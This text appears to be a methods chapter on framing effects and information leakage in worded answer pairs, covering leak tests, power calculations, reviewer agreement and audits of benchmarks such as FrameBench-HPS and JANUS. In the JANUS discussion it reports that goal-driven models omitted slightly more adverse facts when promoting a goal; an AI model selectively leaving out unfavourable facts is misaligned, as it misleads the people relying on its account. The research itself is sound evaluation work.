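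The results count against Kahneman's claim that people who show framing effects wish they did not. They give weaker support to the view that framing effects are reasonable. The beef ratings averaged slightly below the midpoint both before and after the arguments, and people who had just answered inconsistently had a motive to call inconsistency reasonable. McKenzie and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Nielsen and Rehbeck that took a different approach and got rather different results. A majority of participants can also be wrong about what is rational, so the evidence about speakers and listeners is a stronger argument for McKenzie and colleagues' position.

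### Risky choices

That evidence mostly concerns attribute frames, which describe one property of one thing. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody has established the same explanation for risky choices such as the disease problem. Establishing it would require showing both that a speaker's wording reveals something and that the circumstances that lead speakers to choose a wording justify the listener's response to it.

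This is harder to show when both options share a frame. The version of the problem that says "200 people will be saved" under Program A also describes the gamble in terms of lives saved. The wording might still suggest that the speaker favours Program A, but someone would have to explain why describing both options in terms of lives saved recommends the sure one.

Sher and McKenzie found preliminary evidence that the wording of the sure option leaks the speaker's preference. Participants read complete descriptions of both programmes, chose one, and then described the programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But whichever option they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths. They did not produce the matching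 frames of the disease problem, so the result does not show what those frames leak.

### When a rater prefers one answer of a pair

Suppose raters who read "90% survived" score a treatment higher than raters who read "10% died". Whether this is an error depends on what they knew and what the tester asked them to judge.

If the answer does not state the usual survival rate, raters who do not know it may infer it from the wording. That inference would be wrong for this text, because the tester chose the frame at random, but sound for most texts they read. If the tester told them the frame was chosen at random, the wording would no longer be evidence of the usual rate, and leakage could not justify the gap.

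Leakage can justify the direction of a gap without justifying its size. In the worked example, a rational patient's ratings differed by 1.3 points. A gap of about 2.4 points, the size Leong and colleagues found for their survival pair, would be rational only if speakers had stronger habits. If the possible ratings are still 4 and 8, doctors would have to say "10% die" about 80% of the time when a treatment is worse than usual and 20% of the time when it is better. A tester needs some estimate of how speakers behave before calling a gap too large to be rational.

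The effect of the wording also depends on what raters are asked to judge. A rater judging the treatment may use the wording as a clue to how good the treatment is, while a rater judging the answer may ask whether the wording would mislead a patient. If 20% of patients die with the usual treatment, "10% die" is true but may make the new treatment seem unusually dangerous, so a rater who knows the usual figure can reasonably mark that answer down. If only 5% usually die, the same rater has reason to mark down "90% survive" because it may make the new treatment seem safer than it is.

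These experiments tested people. A language model trained on human writing may have picked up the same habits of inference, but a gap in its scores doesn't prove it, since the model could score an answer lower just for containing the word "die".

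## Testing a pair for leaks and repairing it

To test whether a pair leaks, a builder can show each reader one of the two answers and ask for estimates of things it does not state, such as what is usual, what came before and what the writer recommends. If the estimates differ between frames by more than chance would produce, readers have inferred something from the choice of wording. This background-inference test follows a basketball experiment by Leong and colleagues.

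### The basketball experiment

Leong and colleagues randomly assigned 414 students to six groups. The students all imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and read about a high-school player whose performance was "quite unusual".

One group of raters read that a player made 40% of his shots last season, and another group read that he missed 60%. Both groups used a slider from 0 to 10 to rate how valuable he would be to the team.

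Two other groups, the estimators, read the same descriptions and, instead of rating the player, estimated what percentage of shots a typical high-school player makes or misses.

The remaining two groups, the yoked raters, saw the percentages of shots both made and missed in every description. They all read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%. Each also read one estimator's figure for the typical player, presented as background information. If the estimator had written that typical players make 25% of their shots, the yoked rater read that they make 25% and miss 75%.

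| Task | "Made 40%" | "Missed 60%" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: value of the player | 4.93 | 3.42 | 1.51 |
| Estimators: shots a typical player makes | 42% | 49% | 7 points |
| Yoked raters: value of the player, by what their estimator had read | 5.50 | 4.46 | 1.04 |

The "missed" wording led estimators to imagine a better typical player, which makes a 40% success rate look worse. Yoked raters who received those estimates gave lower ratings, although all yoked raters read the same description of the player.

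The yoked design shows that the inferences people draw from a frame are enough to produce a framing effect, but not that they cause all of the ordinary effect. The yoked gap was about two-thirds of the ordinary gap. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to show that the gaps were equal. Leong and colleagues also accept that associations could have shaped the estimates, if the positive word "made" led readers to think of the player as above average.

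The gap between the estimates is the weakest part of the evidence. It was only just significant (p = .046) after Leong and colleagues excluded eight estimators who gave 40% as typical, which contradicts "quite unusual". With those eight included, p was .065.

The question also changed with the frame, because one group completed "make ___ %" and the other "miss ___ %". People who tend to write low numbers would underestimate makes in one group and misses in the other. That would produce a gap in the predicted direction even if the description leaked no information.

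### Readers who already know what is usual

Leong and colleagues also tested whether knowing the usual level shrinks the framing effect. The 364 people who rated the treatment with 85% survival also rated a prospect for a professional basketball team, who either "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws. This is a poor record, since only 6 of 122 players in the professional league's statistics that season were below 60%. Each person then took a six-question quiz that measured their knowledge of professional basketball.

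In Leong and colleagues' model, the framing gap was 2.27 points for people who got no quiz answers right and 0.56 for people who got all six. For the medical treatment, the gap barely changed, from 2.46 to 2.38. The basketball experts therefore did not simply ignore wording in general.

However, the study did not assign knowledge at random. In an unplanned analysis, women showed the expected pattern, but men showed no framing effect regardless of their score.

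### Testing an assistant's answer

The same method works for an assistant's answer to a patient who asks about a treatment. One group reads "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 90% survived at least five years", and the other reads "10% died within five years" about the same adults. Both groups then answer the same questions:

| Possible leak | Question |
|---|---|
| Usual level | Of 100 adults who have the usual treatment for this disease, how many would you expect to be alive after five years, and how many dead? |
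| Earlier level | Of 100 adults who had this same treatment ten years ago, how many would you expect to have been alive after five years, and how many dead? |
| Recommendation | Do you think the writer would advise the patient to have this treatment? (0 = definitely not, 10 = definitely) |

Asking for both numbers, which must add up to 100, avoids the problem with "make" and "miss". The builder can also randomise whether "alive" or "dead" comes first.

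One group should estimate the usual survival rate and another should rate the treatment, because someone who has just made the estimate may use it when rating. If the estimates differ, a yoked group can show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Each member would read that 90% survived and 10% died, see one estimator's figure for the usual treatment, and rate the new treatment.

It is also worth checking whether the readers' inference is justified. Holmes and colleagues tested inferences in both directions, from wording to belief and from belief to wording. A builder can tell one group of writers that the treatment is better than usual and another that it is worse, then ask each writer to choose which answer to send. The rates at which each group chooses each answer can then be used in Bayes' rule.

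### How many readers the test needs

The number of readers depends on the size of the leak, which researchers often express as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The estimates in the basketball experiment differed by 7 points and had a standard deviation of about 19, so d was 0.36. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.36² ≈ 121 readers

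The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Leong and colleagues had 69 and 61 estimators after exclusions. If the true d was 0.36, their chance of a significant result was only slightly above 50%.

Small studies that just reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, so 120 readers per group is a minimum. If the true d is 0.2, each group needs about 390. Holmes and colleagues aimed for 300 people per condition in their first experiment and note that similar framing studies have used about 100.

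A non-significant difference does not show that a pair is free of leaks. Suppose a builder tests 50 readers per group and finds a d of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.2 to 0.6, includes zero, so the difference is not significant. But the interval also includes 0.36, the size of the basketball leak.

To show that any leak is small, the builder needs an equivalence test. This involves choosing a margin in advance, such as d = 0.2 in either direction, and checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. If there is no true difference, an 80% chance of passing requires:

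n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.2² ≈ 430 readers per group

The 1.645 is the critical value for testing each side of the margin at the 5% level. The 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failing on each side, which leaves an 80% chance of passing overall. With 430 readers per group, the observed d has to be below about 0.09 to pass. If the true difference is 0.1, each group needs about 1,240 readers.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used equivalence tests to study whether longer reasoning changes how language models interpret words. One measure was how often a model took a word such as "adequate" to imply "not good". For Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning raised this by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.3. That change is not significant, but the interval extends well past the 3-point equivalence margin, so it does not show equivalence either. Only 2 of 42 models passed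 the equivalence test on this measure.

The margin should depend on how much an inference could change the ratings. In the basketball experiment, a d of 0.2 would be a difference of about 4 percentage points in the estimates. A 7-point gap in estimates led to a gap of 1.04 in the yoked ratings, so a 4-point gap might produce one of about 0.6. A tester who cares about effects that small needs a tighter margin, and halving it to 0.1 raises the requirement to about 1,700 readers per group.

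### Four repairs and their costs

When a pair leaks, the builder can change the answers, the instructions or the raters:

| Repair | In the survival pair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the usual level | "90% survived, compared with 85% on the usual treatment" and "10% died, compared with 15% on the usual treatment" | Needs a reliable figure and adds a second framed number |
| Give both frames | "90% survived and 10% died" in both answers | Leaves no framing difference in that fact |
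| Disclose the random wording | Raters learn that a computer chose the wording at random | Did not reduce the effect when tested |
| Use raters who know the domain | Specialists who know the usual survival rate | The results may not apply to other raters |

**Stating the usual level** gives every rater the information that the basketball experts already had, so it should shrink the gap in ratings. However, it does not remove an implicit recommendation, and the added figure can hide an effect. If the new treatment is clearly better than the usual one, raters may put both answers near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a gap.

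For language models, extra background does not reliably work. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between a safe and a risky option. With no information cards, all six models chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, for three of them:

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
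|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Four cards almost removed GPT-4.1's gap but left GPT-4o-mini's slightly larger than before, so a tester has to check this repair on each model. Because these figures come from risky choices, they are only a rough guide to attribute frames.

**Giving both frames** is most useful for facts not under test. For example, a tester studying the punctuality sentence in the night-train answer could write in both versions that 70 passengers slept well and 30 did not. The two-sided wording is not a neutral midpoint, though. The yoked raters, who read both frames, gave the basketball player about 5.0 on average, compared with 4.2 for the ordinary raters. Leong and colleagues suggest that the double frame was partly responsible, citing a 2016 study by Kreiner and Gamliel in which two-sided descriptions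 received relatively favourable ratings. The yoked raters also had a figure for the typical player, so the comparison does not isolate the double frame's effect.

Removing a gap with a two-sided wording does not prove that the gap came from a leak. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) provides evidence that attention also contributes to framing effects. Naming both outcomes may work by drawing attention to the one a single frame omits.

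**Disclosing that the wording was chosen at random** should make the frame uninformative with little effort, but it did not significantly change the size of the framing effect in Leong (2020), *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*. The study gave 439 students the description of the player who made 40% or missed 60% of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen how to phrase the figure, and others that a computer had chosen at random. The "made" wording got higher ratings in both groups.

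Two follow-up studies described a friend reading out a torn label on a package of ground beef. If only "15% fat" is legible, the friend has little choice of wording, so saying "15% fat" should reveal less than usual. If the friend says "85% lean" when that part of the label is missing, the choice should reveal more. Neither situation significantly changed the framing effect.

Leong suspects that people make the inference automatically and cannot combine it with what they know about how someone chose the wording. Sher and McKenzie had made a similar comparison with facial expressions, in which Bob may know that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of Sue's mouth and still get the impression that she is happy. However, the basketball result would look the same if the gap came from associations with "made" and "missed". The study collected only ratings, which cannot distinguish these explanations.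 Also asking for estimates of the typical player would help.

The disclosure is still useful as a control, because leakage cannot justify any gap that remains.

**Raters who know the domain** may not know the figure that matters. Medical students and doctors have shown framing effects in hypothetical treatment choices. Leong and colleagues attribute these effects partly to the scenarios' lack of detail. A tester should therefore ask specialists for the usual survival rate instead of assuming they know it. Skill with numbers could also explain a smaller framing gap among specialists, since *Outcome proportions, numeracy, and attribute-framing bias* (2017) found that less numerate people were typically more susceptible to attribute framing.

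### When the writer wants the reader to be wrong

Readers can stop using frames as evidence when they have reason to distrust the writer. Leong and McKenzie, in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a guessing game. A messenger saw two cups of water and described one of them by how full or empty it was. A guesser saw only the description and guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other. For 16 rounds, both players earned a point for each correct guess. For the next 16, the messenger earned a point only when the guesser was wrong.

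Leong gives the full results in the 2020 dissertation:

| Choice | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger says "full" when the hidden cup is emptier | 76% | 58% |
| Messenger says "full" when the hidden cup is fuller | 27% | 60% |
| Guesser says "fuller" after reading "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Guesser says "fuller" after reading "empty" | 33% | 50% |

When the players' interests were opposed, the messengers' wording no longer depended on the hidden cup, and the guessers stopped relying on the wording. The guessers may have worked this out from the messengers' motives or learned it from the feedback after each round. The opposed rounds always came second, so practice could also have contributed.

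Some of the original pattern probably came from matching the word "full" with "fuller". In an extra study where players had shared interests, Leong asked 49 pairs how the hidden cup compared with the described one. Players then used the expected code in 40% of rounds and its exact opposite in another 40%. A background-inference test should therefore vary which item the question names first.

A tester could try to repair the leak by making raters distrust the source, attributing both answers to someone with a motive to mislead, such as a salesperson for a rival treatment. But the raters might then doubt the 90% figure itself, which would be a worse problem than the leak.

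### When a repair removes the effect of interest

Whether to repair a leak depends on what the tester wants to know. If a hospital wants to know how an assistant's wording affects patients' opinions of a treatment, the inferences drawn from that wording are part of the effect, because real patients will draw them too. Adding the usual survival rate to both answers would remove some of that effect, unless the assistant will also give the rate in practice.

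Some testers want to know whether raters respond to wording that tells them nothing new. If they don't repair a leaking pair, they could mistake a sensible inference for a bias.

Testing the pair with and without the usual level helps with both questions. If the plain answers produce a gap of 1.5 points and the repaired answers a gap of 0.6, stating the usual level has reduced the gap by 0.9 points. Blocking the inference may not explain the whole reduction, because the extra number could also distract raters from the frame or push ratings towards one end of the scale.

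Comparing two gaps takes four times as many raters as measuring one, because there are four groups instead of two and each needs twice as many raters to detect a difference of the same size.

The repaired pair needs its own leak test, with new readers. If both answers now state the usual survival rate, the main thing left to check is what readers think the writer recommends.

### Whether language models draw these inferences

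Running the test on a language model is much cheaper than recruiting 860 people, but models often interpret text more literally than its writers intended. In *PILAPS* (2026), eight models answered questions about implied meaning. On short constructed items in English, they were right 73% of the time, and 79% of their errors were literal readings. In extended dialogues, accuracy fell to 50%. Prompting the models to consider people's mental states raised accuracy on both by only about three points.

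The amount of reasoning a model does also affects how it interprets a sentence. Kou and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. More reasoning made 30 of 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 drew the "not all" inference 20.6 percentage points less often than with minimal effort, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew it 8.9 points more often.

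Reasoning often improved other inferences. Qwen3-8B became 17.5 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers, where the reader has to work out a "yes" or "no" from context. Neither result shows how reasoning would affect the inference from "10% died" to a lower usual death rate, because that inference depends on both the words and the context.

The question format can reverse the effect of more reasoning. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew the "not all" inference 21.2 points more often when the options were "yes" and "no", but 5.1 points less often when it had three options. A leak test on a model should therefore use more than one question format and record the reasoning setting.

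Models may also handle implied content differently when writing than when reading. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) found systematic differences between how models produced pragmatic language and how they judged it. Its tasks did not include implicatures, but the finding is a reason to test both whether a model chooses "10% died" to describe a worse-than-usual treatment and what it infers from reading those words.

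Published scenarios are risky to use in tests because models may have learned the expected results in training. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on models, with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. The framing effect depended on the prompt naming the experiment, and it was larger with an invented scenario than with the textbook one. Bose tested framing on only one model, gpt-oss-120B, but a builder should still write new pairs instead of reusing the basketball player scenario, and should keep the word "framing" out of the prompt.

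### Using models in place of human readers

Even a model that draws inferences from frames may not draw the same ones as people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses models to simulate participants. In the largest comparison it cites, of 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

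If a single model had both of those rates, its results would show a leak about equally often whether or not people showed one, so they would be almost useless. The actual false-alarm rate may be lower, because some of the human studies could have missed real effects. Hullman and colleagues also report that models overestimate the size of human effects.

Models are more useful for deciding what to test on people. A builder can run 200 pairs through a model, look for confusing questions and unexpected inferences, and revise the pairs before recruiting anyone. This exploratory work cannot establish that a pair is free of leaks.

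To estimate the average leak across the whole set, a builder can combine model and human data, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. In a simple version, a model answers the background questions for all 200 pairs, and people answer them for 40 pairs picked at random. Suppose the model's estimates of the usual level differ between frames by an average of 9 points across all 200 pairs. On the 40 shared pairs, the average gap is 10 points for the model and 6 for people. The model's gap is therefore 4 points too large on those pairs, and subtracting 4 from 9 gives a corrected estimate of 5 points for the whole set. This corrects only the average, so it does not show which of the other 160 pairs leak.

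If the raters will be language models, the tester needs to know what those models infer, even if people would infer something different. The leak test should therefore use the same model version and reasoning setting as the ratings, with a fresh session for each question. Running one model 430 times on one pair shows how much that model's responses vary, but it isn't equivalent to asking 430 people, because the runs provide no evidence about any other model.

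## Assembling a set of pairs and judging its quality

A full leak test takes about 860 readers per pair, while checking that two percentages add up to 100 takes a program an instant. A builder with a large set should therefore run the cheap checks first and save the expensive ones for the pairs that pass:

| Order | Check | Who decides | If a pair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numbers, complements and length | A program | The builder corrects or drops it |
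| 2 | Entailment in both directions | Models flag pairs, and a person decides | The builder corrects real faults and overrules false alarms |
| 3 | Full reading of every remaining pair | Two people, working separately | They settle it or mark it as disputed |
| 4 | Difference in tone | A model judge, checked by people | The builder strengthens the contrast or drops the pair |
| 5 | Leaks, on a sample of pairs | Readers who are new to the pairs | The builder repairs pairs of that kind or reports the leak |

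The models in step 2 should not reject pairs on their own, because they may reject the ones with the strongest frames. If two people each read all 200 pairs at three minutes per pair, the work takes 20 hours in total. Testing all 200 for leaks would take 172,000 readers, so the builder has to test only a few, picked at random from each kind of frame.

A corrected pair goes back to step 1, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

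### Instructions for reviewers

Reviewers need a strict definition of a fault. The scale used in *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on reworded text, would be too lenient for answer pairs. GPT-5.4 scored the rewordings from 1 (intent broken) to 5 (identical intent and information), and the paper reports the share that scored 2 or lower. No reworded parameter description scored that low, although one changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure". Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so that change would make an answer pair faulty.

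For answer pairs, the instructions could read:

> 1. Read the question, the background assumptions, the fact record and both answers.
> 2. Try to describe a situation in which Answer 1 is true and Answer 2 is false. Then try the reverse.
> 3. Underline any word that adds a judgement, cause, comparison or degree missing from the record.
> 4. Decide which answer sounds more favourable, or choose "neither".
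> 5. Mark the pair SOUND, FAULTY or UNSURE, and give your reason.

The reviewers should see the two answers in random order and should not see the models' verdicts or each other's.

A trial round helps to find unclear instructions. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how language models with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in a health plan, present fixed facts. Two of the researchers scored the same 40 of their 160 scenarios for quality, then divided up the rest, cross-reviewing any that were flagged. Dividing the work is reasonable for judging whether a scenario is realistic, but both reviewers should read every pair when checking equivalence, because one person can easily miss a changed time window.

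### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can look high when faults are rare, because two reviewers who pass almost everything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 8 of 100 pairs, and they flag 4 pairs in common. They agree on 92 pairs, the 4 that both flagged and the 88 that both passed. Chance agreement is 0.08² + 0.92², or 85.3%, so kappa is only (0.920 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or about 0.46.

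The counts also give a rough estimate of how many faulty pairs both reviewers missed, assuming that every flag is right and that the reviewers miss faults independently. Each reviewer caught half of the faults that the other found, so the estimated total is 8 × 8/4 = 16 faulty pairs. Together they flagged 12, which leaves about 4 among the 88 pairs that both passed. The real number is probably higher, since some faults are hard for anyone to notice.

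A published set should include the counts as well as kappa. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests models on altered prompts, reports 94.0% raw agreement between people and a model judge and a weighted kappa of 0.678. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when scores are close.

### Disputed pairs

When only one reviewer marks a pair as faulty, the builder can first check that reviewer's counterexample against the background assumptions. If it fits them, the pair needs correcting. If it depends on something they rule out, such as a patient whose fate is unknown, the reviewer may withdraw the objection. A third reviewer can decide the remaining cases. The builder should calculate agreement from the verdicts reviewers gave before any discussion.

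Dropping every disputed pair may remove the strongest frames, so it is better to keep the ones the third reviewer accepts, label them as disputed, and report the framing effect with and without them. Faghih and colleagues did something similar with reworded questions. They repeated their analysis under stricter filters and reached the same conclusions.

### Controls

**Paraphrase controls** are pairs of answers that differ in wording but not in frame, such as "90% survived at least five years" and "90% were still alive after five years". A tester can use them to measure how much ratings move when only the wording changes. If the two ratings in a framing pair differ by 0.9 points on average, ignoring direction, and those in a paraphrase control differ by 0.3, the tester should compare the 0.9 with 0.3, not zero.

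**Deliberately faulty pairs** can test both reviewers and raters. Adding them to the pairs under review shows how many faults the reviewers catch. *Brittlebench* did this with plausible but deficient paraphrases. Adding them to the pairs for rating shows whether raters respond to facts at all. If raters give 90% survival and 70% survival the same score, finding no framing effect is only weak evidence that they resist framing.

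**Repeated ratings** of the same text measure how much scores vary when nothing changes. With a language model, each repeat needs a fresh session.

The tester needs to present each pair in both orders whenever raters see the two answers together. When raters rate answers separately, the tester should randomise the item order and show each rater only one answer from each pair.

**Matched length** keeps raters from rewarding the longer answer. Length should match within each pair and on average across the set, since even one extra word in every negative answer would be a consistent difference. Numbers and hedges should match too. Giannouris and colleagues compared their favourable and adverse facts on these features and called them broadly comparable. The lengths were close, at 9.5 and 10.0 words, as was the use of hedges such as "may", but 26.7% of the adverse facts contained numerical detail,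 compared with 16.7% of the favourable ones. A gap that large would be worth fixing in a set of answer pairs.

### Checking that the frames differ in tone

A pair of equivalent answers is useless for testing framing if both answers sound the same. A tone check could follow the framing judge in *JANUS*, a small language model (Qwen3-8B) that receives a source fact, a label saying whether the fact is favourable or adverse, the institution's goal and a sentence expressing the fact. It scores the sentence 1 if the wording favours the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" favours the goal of enrolment.

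Giannouris and colleagues checked 100 of these scores by hand, choosing about a third from each of the judge's three labels:

| Manual label | Judge: −1 | Judge: 0 | Judge: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 25 |

The judge matched the manual label in 79 cases and was within one step in 97. Kappa was 0.685, or 0.731 with partial credit for near misses. The judge was most reliable on sentences it scored as unfavourable, getting 30 of 33 right. Of the 34 sentences it scored as neutral, 10 were not neutral, and 8 of those were unfavourable. A builder who dropped every answer the judge scored as neutral would therefore lose some good negative frames.

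The size of the scores also depends on which model is the judge. When Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, scored the same sentences, the average framing shift for one model's responses rose from 0.185 to 0.294. The tone score is therefore better for sorting pairs than for measuring how strong a frame is.

The *JANUS* judge needs two changes before it can check answer pairs. The manual labels treated a clear, direct restatement of a fact as neutral, which would include "10% died within five years". The builder can instead show the judge both answers, in each order, and ask which sounds more favourable to the treatment. The judge should also see only pairs that have passed the equivalence checks, because otherwise a pair could score better through added words such as "just".

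A builder who changes the prompt has to repeat the manual check, because the 79% applies only to the original task.

### How much damage faulty pairs do

Suppose wording has no effect on the raters, but 8% of the pairs differ in content. In each faulty pair, the positive answer contains an extra piece of good news, and raters rightly score it 1 point higher. The average gap across the set is then 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.08 points, which a tester would report as a framing effect.

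Adding more pairs of the same quality makes the false effect look more convincing. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error with 1,000 pairs is about 0.02, so the false effect would be four standard errors from zero.

Faults can favour either frame. Let E be the true framing effect, f the share of faulty pairs, m the number of points by which raters rightly prefer the better answer in a faulty pair, and q the share of faulty pairs in which the better answer has the positive frame. Then:

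Reported effect = E + f × m × (2q − 1)

With f = 0.08, m = 1 and no true effect, the results are:

| Faulty pairs that favour the positive frame | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | −0.04 |
| 0% | −0.08 |

The negative values matter too, because they can hide a real effect. If the true effect is 0.08 and every fault favours the negative frame, the tester will report zero.

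When the faults favour both frames equally, the average is right but less precise. If the gaps for sound pairs have a variance of 0.25 and the faults add 0.08, the tester needs about a third more pairs for the same precision. The faults are also unlikely to split exactly evenly. In a set of 200 pairs with 16 faults, each equally likely to favour either frame, chance would typically shift the average by about 0.02 points.

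Balance doesn't help with measures that ignore direction. The average size of the gap would still be 0.08 points in a set with no framing effect. Similarly, a measure of how often a recommendation changes counts every change, whichever frame it favours.

A fault rate of 8% is realistic for text written by models. People disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic filter on 2.0 to 7.6% of the paraphrases it kept. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 classified paraphrased reasoning traces as not equivalent to the originals in 2% of cases for science, 7% for maths and 8% for logic.

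One frame may also contain more faults than the other. When Giannouris and colleagues reviewed the facts that GPT-5.5 had written for *JANUS*, they changed 6.7% of the adverse facts but only 1.7% of the favourable ones. The models they tested also left out slightly more adverse facts than favourable ones when given a goal to promote. A builder should therefore count the faults in each frame separately. If one person or model writes both answers, alternating which frame is written first also helps, so that details lost in the second version are not always missing from the same frame.

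### FrameBench-HPS

FrameBench-HPS, the benchmark in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, is useful to audit because it combines several of these checks. It tests reworded questions rather than reworded answers. In each question, a user describes a decision about health, money, education or work, or a legal matter, gives a probability and asks what to do.

GPT-5 wrote 288 candidate scenarios, and the researchers selected and refined 240. Fixed templates then turned each scenario into 12 prompts, one for each combination of four probabilities (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three frames (gain, loss and neutral), making 2,880 prompts in all. A typical gain prompt gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome", and the matching loss prompt gives a 40% chance that it will not.

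A program checked that the prompts were complete and that the probabilities in each pair added up to exactly 100%. Two people then reviewed all 240 scenarios and their gain and loss versions. They checked that both versions in each pair presented the same decision, facts and consequences, and that neither added a judgement or made the outcome sound more severe. Any scenario that failed was revised, then went through the automatic checks and review again.

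Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Changing the frame changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 groups (32.4%), but only 42 groups (0.63%) switched between "yes" and "no". The most common changes were from "uncertain" with the gain frame to "no" with the loss frame (1,301 groups) and from "yes" to "uncertain" (681). These two make up 92% of the changes, so when the recommendation changed, the loss frame mostly moved it one step towards advising against the action.

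The templates are a strength. "It will lead to a positive outcome" and "it will not lead to a positive outcome" are contradictories, so the two versions are equivalent if readers take the percentages as exact. With the four probabilities used, gain and loss prompts also contain the same numbers equally often across the set. Even if 8% of the scenarios were faulty and every fault changed the recommendation, the faults would explain only 8 of the 32.4 percentage points.

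But a fault in a template would affect every scenario, so reviewing more scenarios would not fix it. For example, all the loss prompts contain "not" and none of the gain prompts do, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of an unfavourable frame from that of a negation.

| Check | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact complements | Arithmetic errors | Whether models read "60%" as "at least 60%" |
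| Two reviewers | Changed facts and added judgements | How often the reviewers agreed, and how many faults both missed |
| Repeated generations | Random variation in a model's answers | How much rewording without a change of frame matters |
| Conversational versions | Dependence on the original templates | Other ways of expressing a loss, such as "fail" |
| Standard form | What happens when both frames become the same text | Whether a model can ignore a frame it still sees |

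The researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three models. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to different frames disagreed in 34.3%. Changing the frame therefore raised disagreement by about 27 percentage points.

A paraphrase control would show how much of the change in recommendations comes from rewording alone. The neutral prompts are close to such a control because they also give the probability of the good outcome. But they call it "the estimated probability of a positive outcome", while the gain prompts give the chance that the action will lead to one. The two are not quite equivalent, since a user might have a 60% chance of a good result whatever they decide. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence that the frame matters, because random sensitivity to wording should move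 recommendations both ways.

The standard form turned both frames into the same sentence and cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. That makes it a practical way to prevent inconsistent advice, but a poor test of whether a model has become less sensitive to frames. A separate instruction tested this more directly by keeping the framed wording and telling the model to rely on the underlying probabilities, which reduced the rate to 22.8%.

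The benchmark also has no leak test. A user who writes "there is a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive outcome" may be signalling doubt, and a model could reasonably respond with more caution. So the 32.4% figure is good evidence that models give different advice after the two frames, but not that every change is an error.

The researchers' method of estimating uncertainty is worth copying. Each scenario produced up to 28 comparisons (four probabilities on seven models), which are not independent, so the researchers resampled whole scenarios to calculate the 95% confidence interval of 30.5% to 34.4%.

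### The two voting scenarios

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, the share of responses choosing option B rose by 64.5 points, from 4.3% to 68.8%, between two prompts about a vote that decides who lives:

- **Scenario A** says that every living human must choose option A or option B. If you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and less than 50% of people choose B, you die.
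- **Scenario B** says that if more than 50% of people choose A, those who chose B die. If more than 50% choose B, everyone survives.

The paper includes a table that treats the outcomes as identical in every case. The prompts themselves state less than that:

| Voter and result | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A, and A wins | Survives | Not stated |
| Chose A, and B wins | Survives | Survives |
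| Chose B, and A wins | Dies | Dies |
| Chose B, and B wins | Not stated | Survives |
| Chose A, and the vote is tied | Survives | Not stated |
| Chose B, and the vote is tied | Not stated | Not stated |

The scenarios are not logically equivalent as written, because neither entails the other. If everyone who chose B died whatever the result, Scenario A would be true and Scenario B false. If everyone died when A won, Scenario B would be true and Scenario A false.

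Most readers would probably fill these gaps by assuming that people die only in the cases mentioned. They would also have to assume that the rules for "you" in Scenario A apply to everyone, that everyone votes in Scenario B, and that a tie counts as a win for B. With all these assumptions, the outcomes match. The tie hardly matters in a vote by every living human, but the other gaps could easily affect a choice.

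Only Scenario A guarantees that option A is safe, and only Scenario B promises that everyone will survive if B wins. Scenario A mentions just the danger to "you", while Scenario B mentions the deaths of other people, which gives a model a reason to help B win. The 64.5 points therefore measure the combined effect of the frame and of what each prompt leaves out, much as in the original disease problem.

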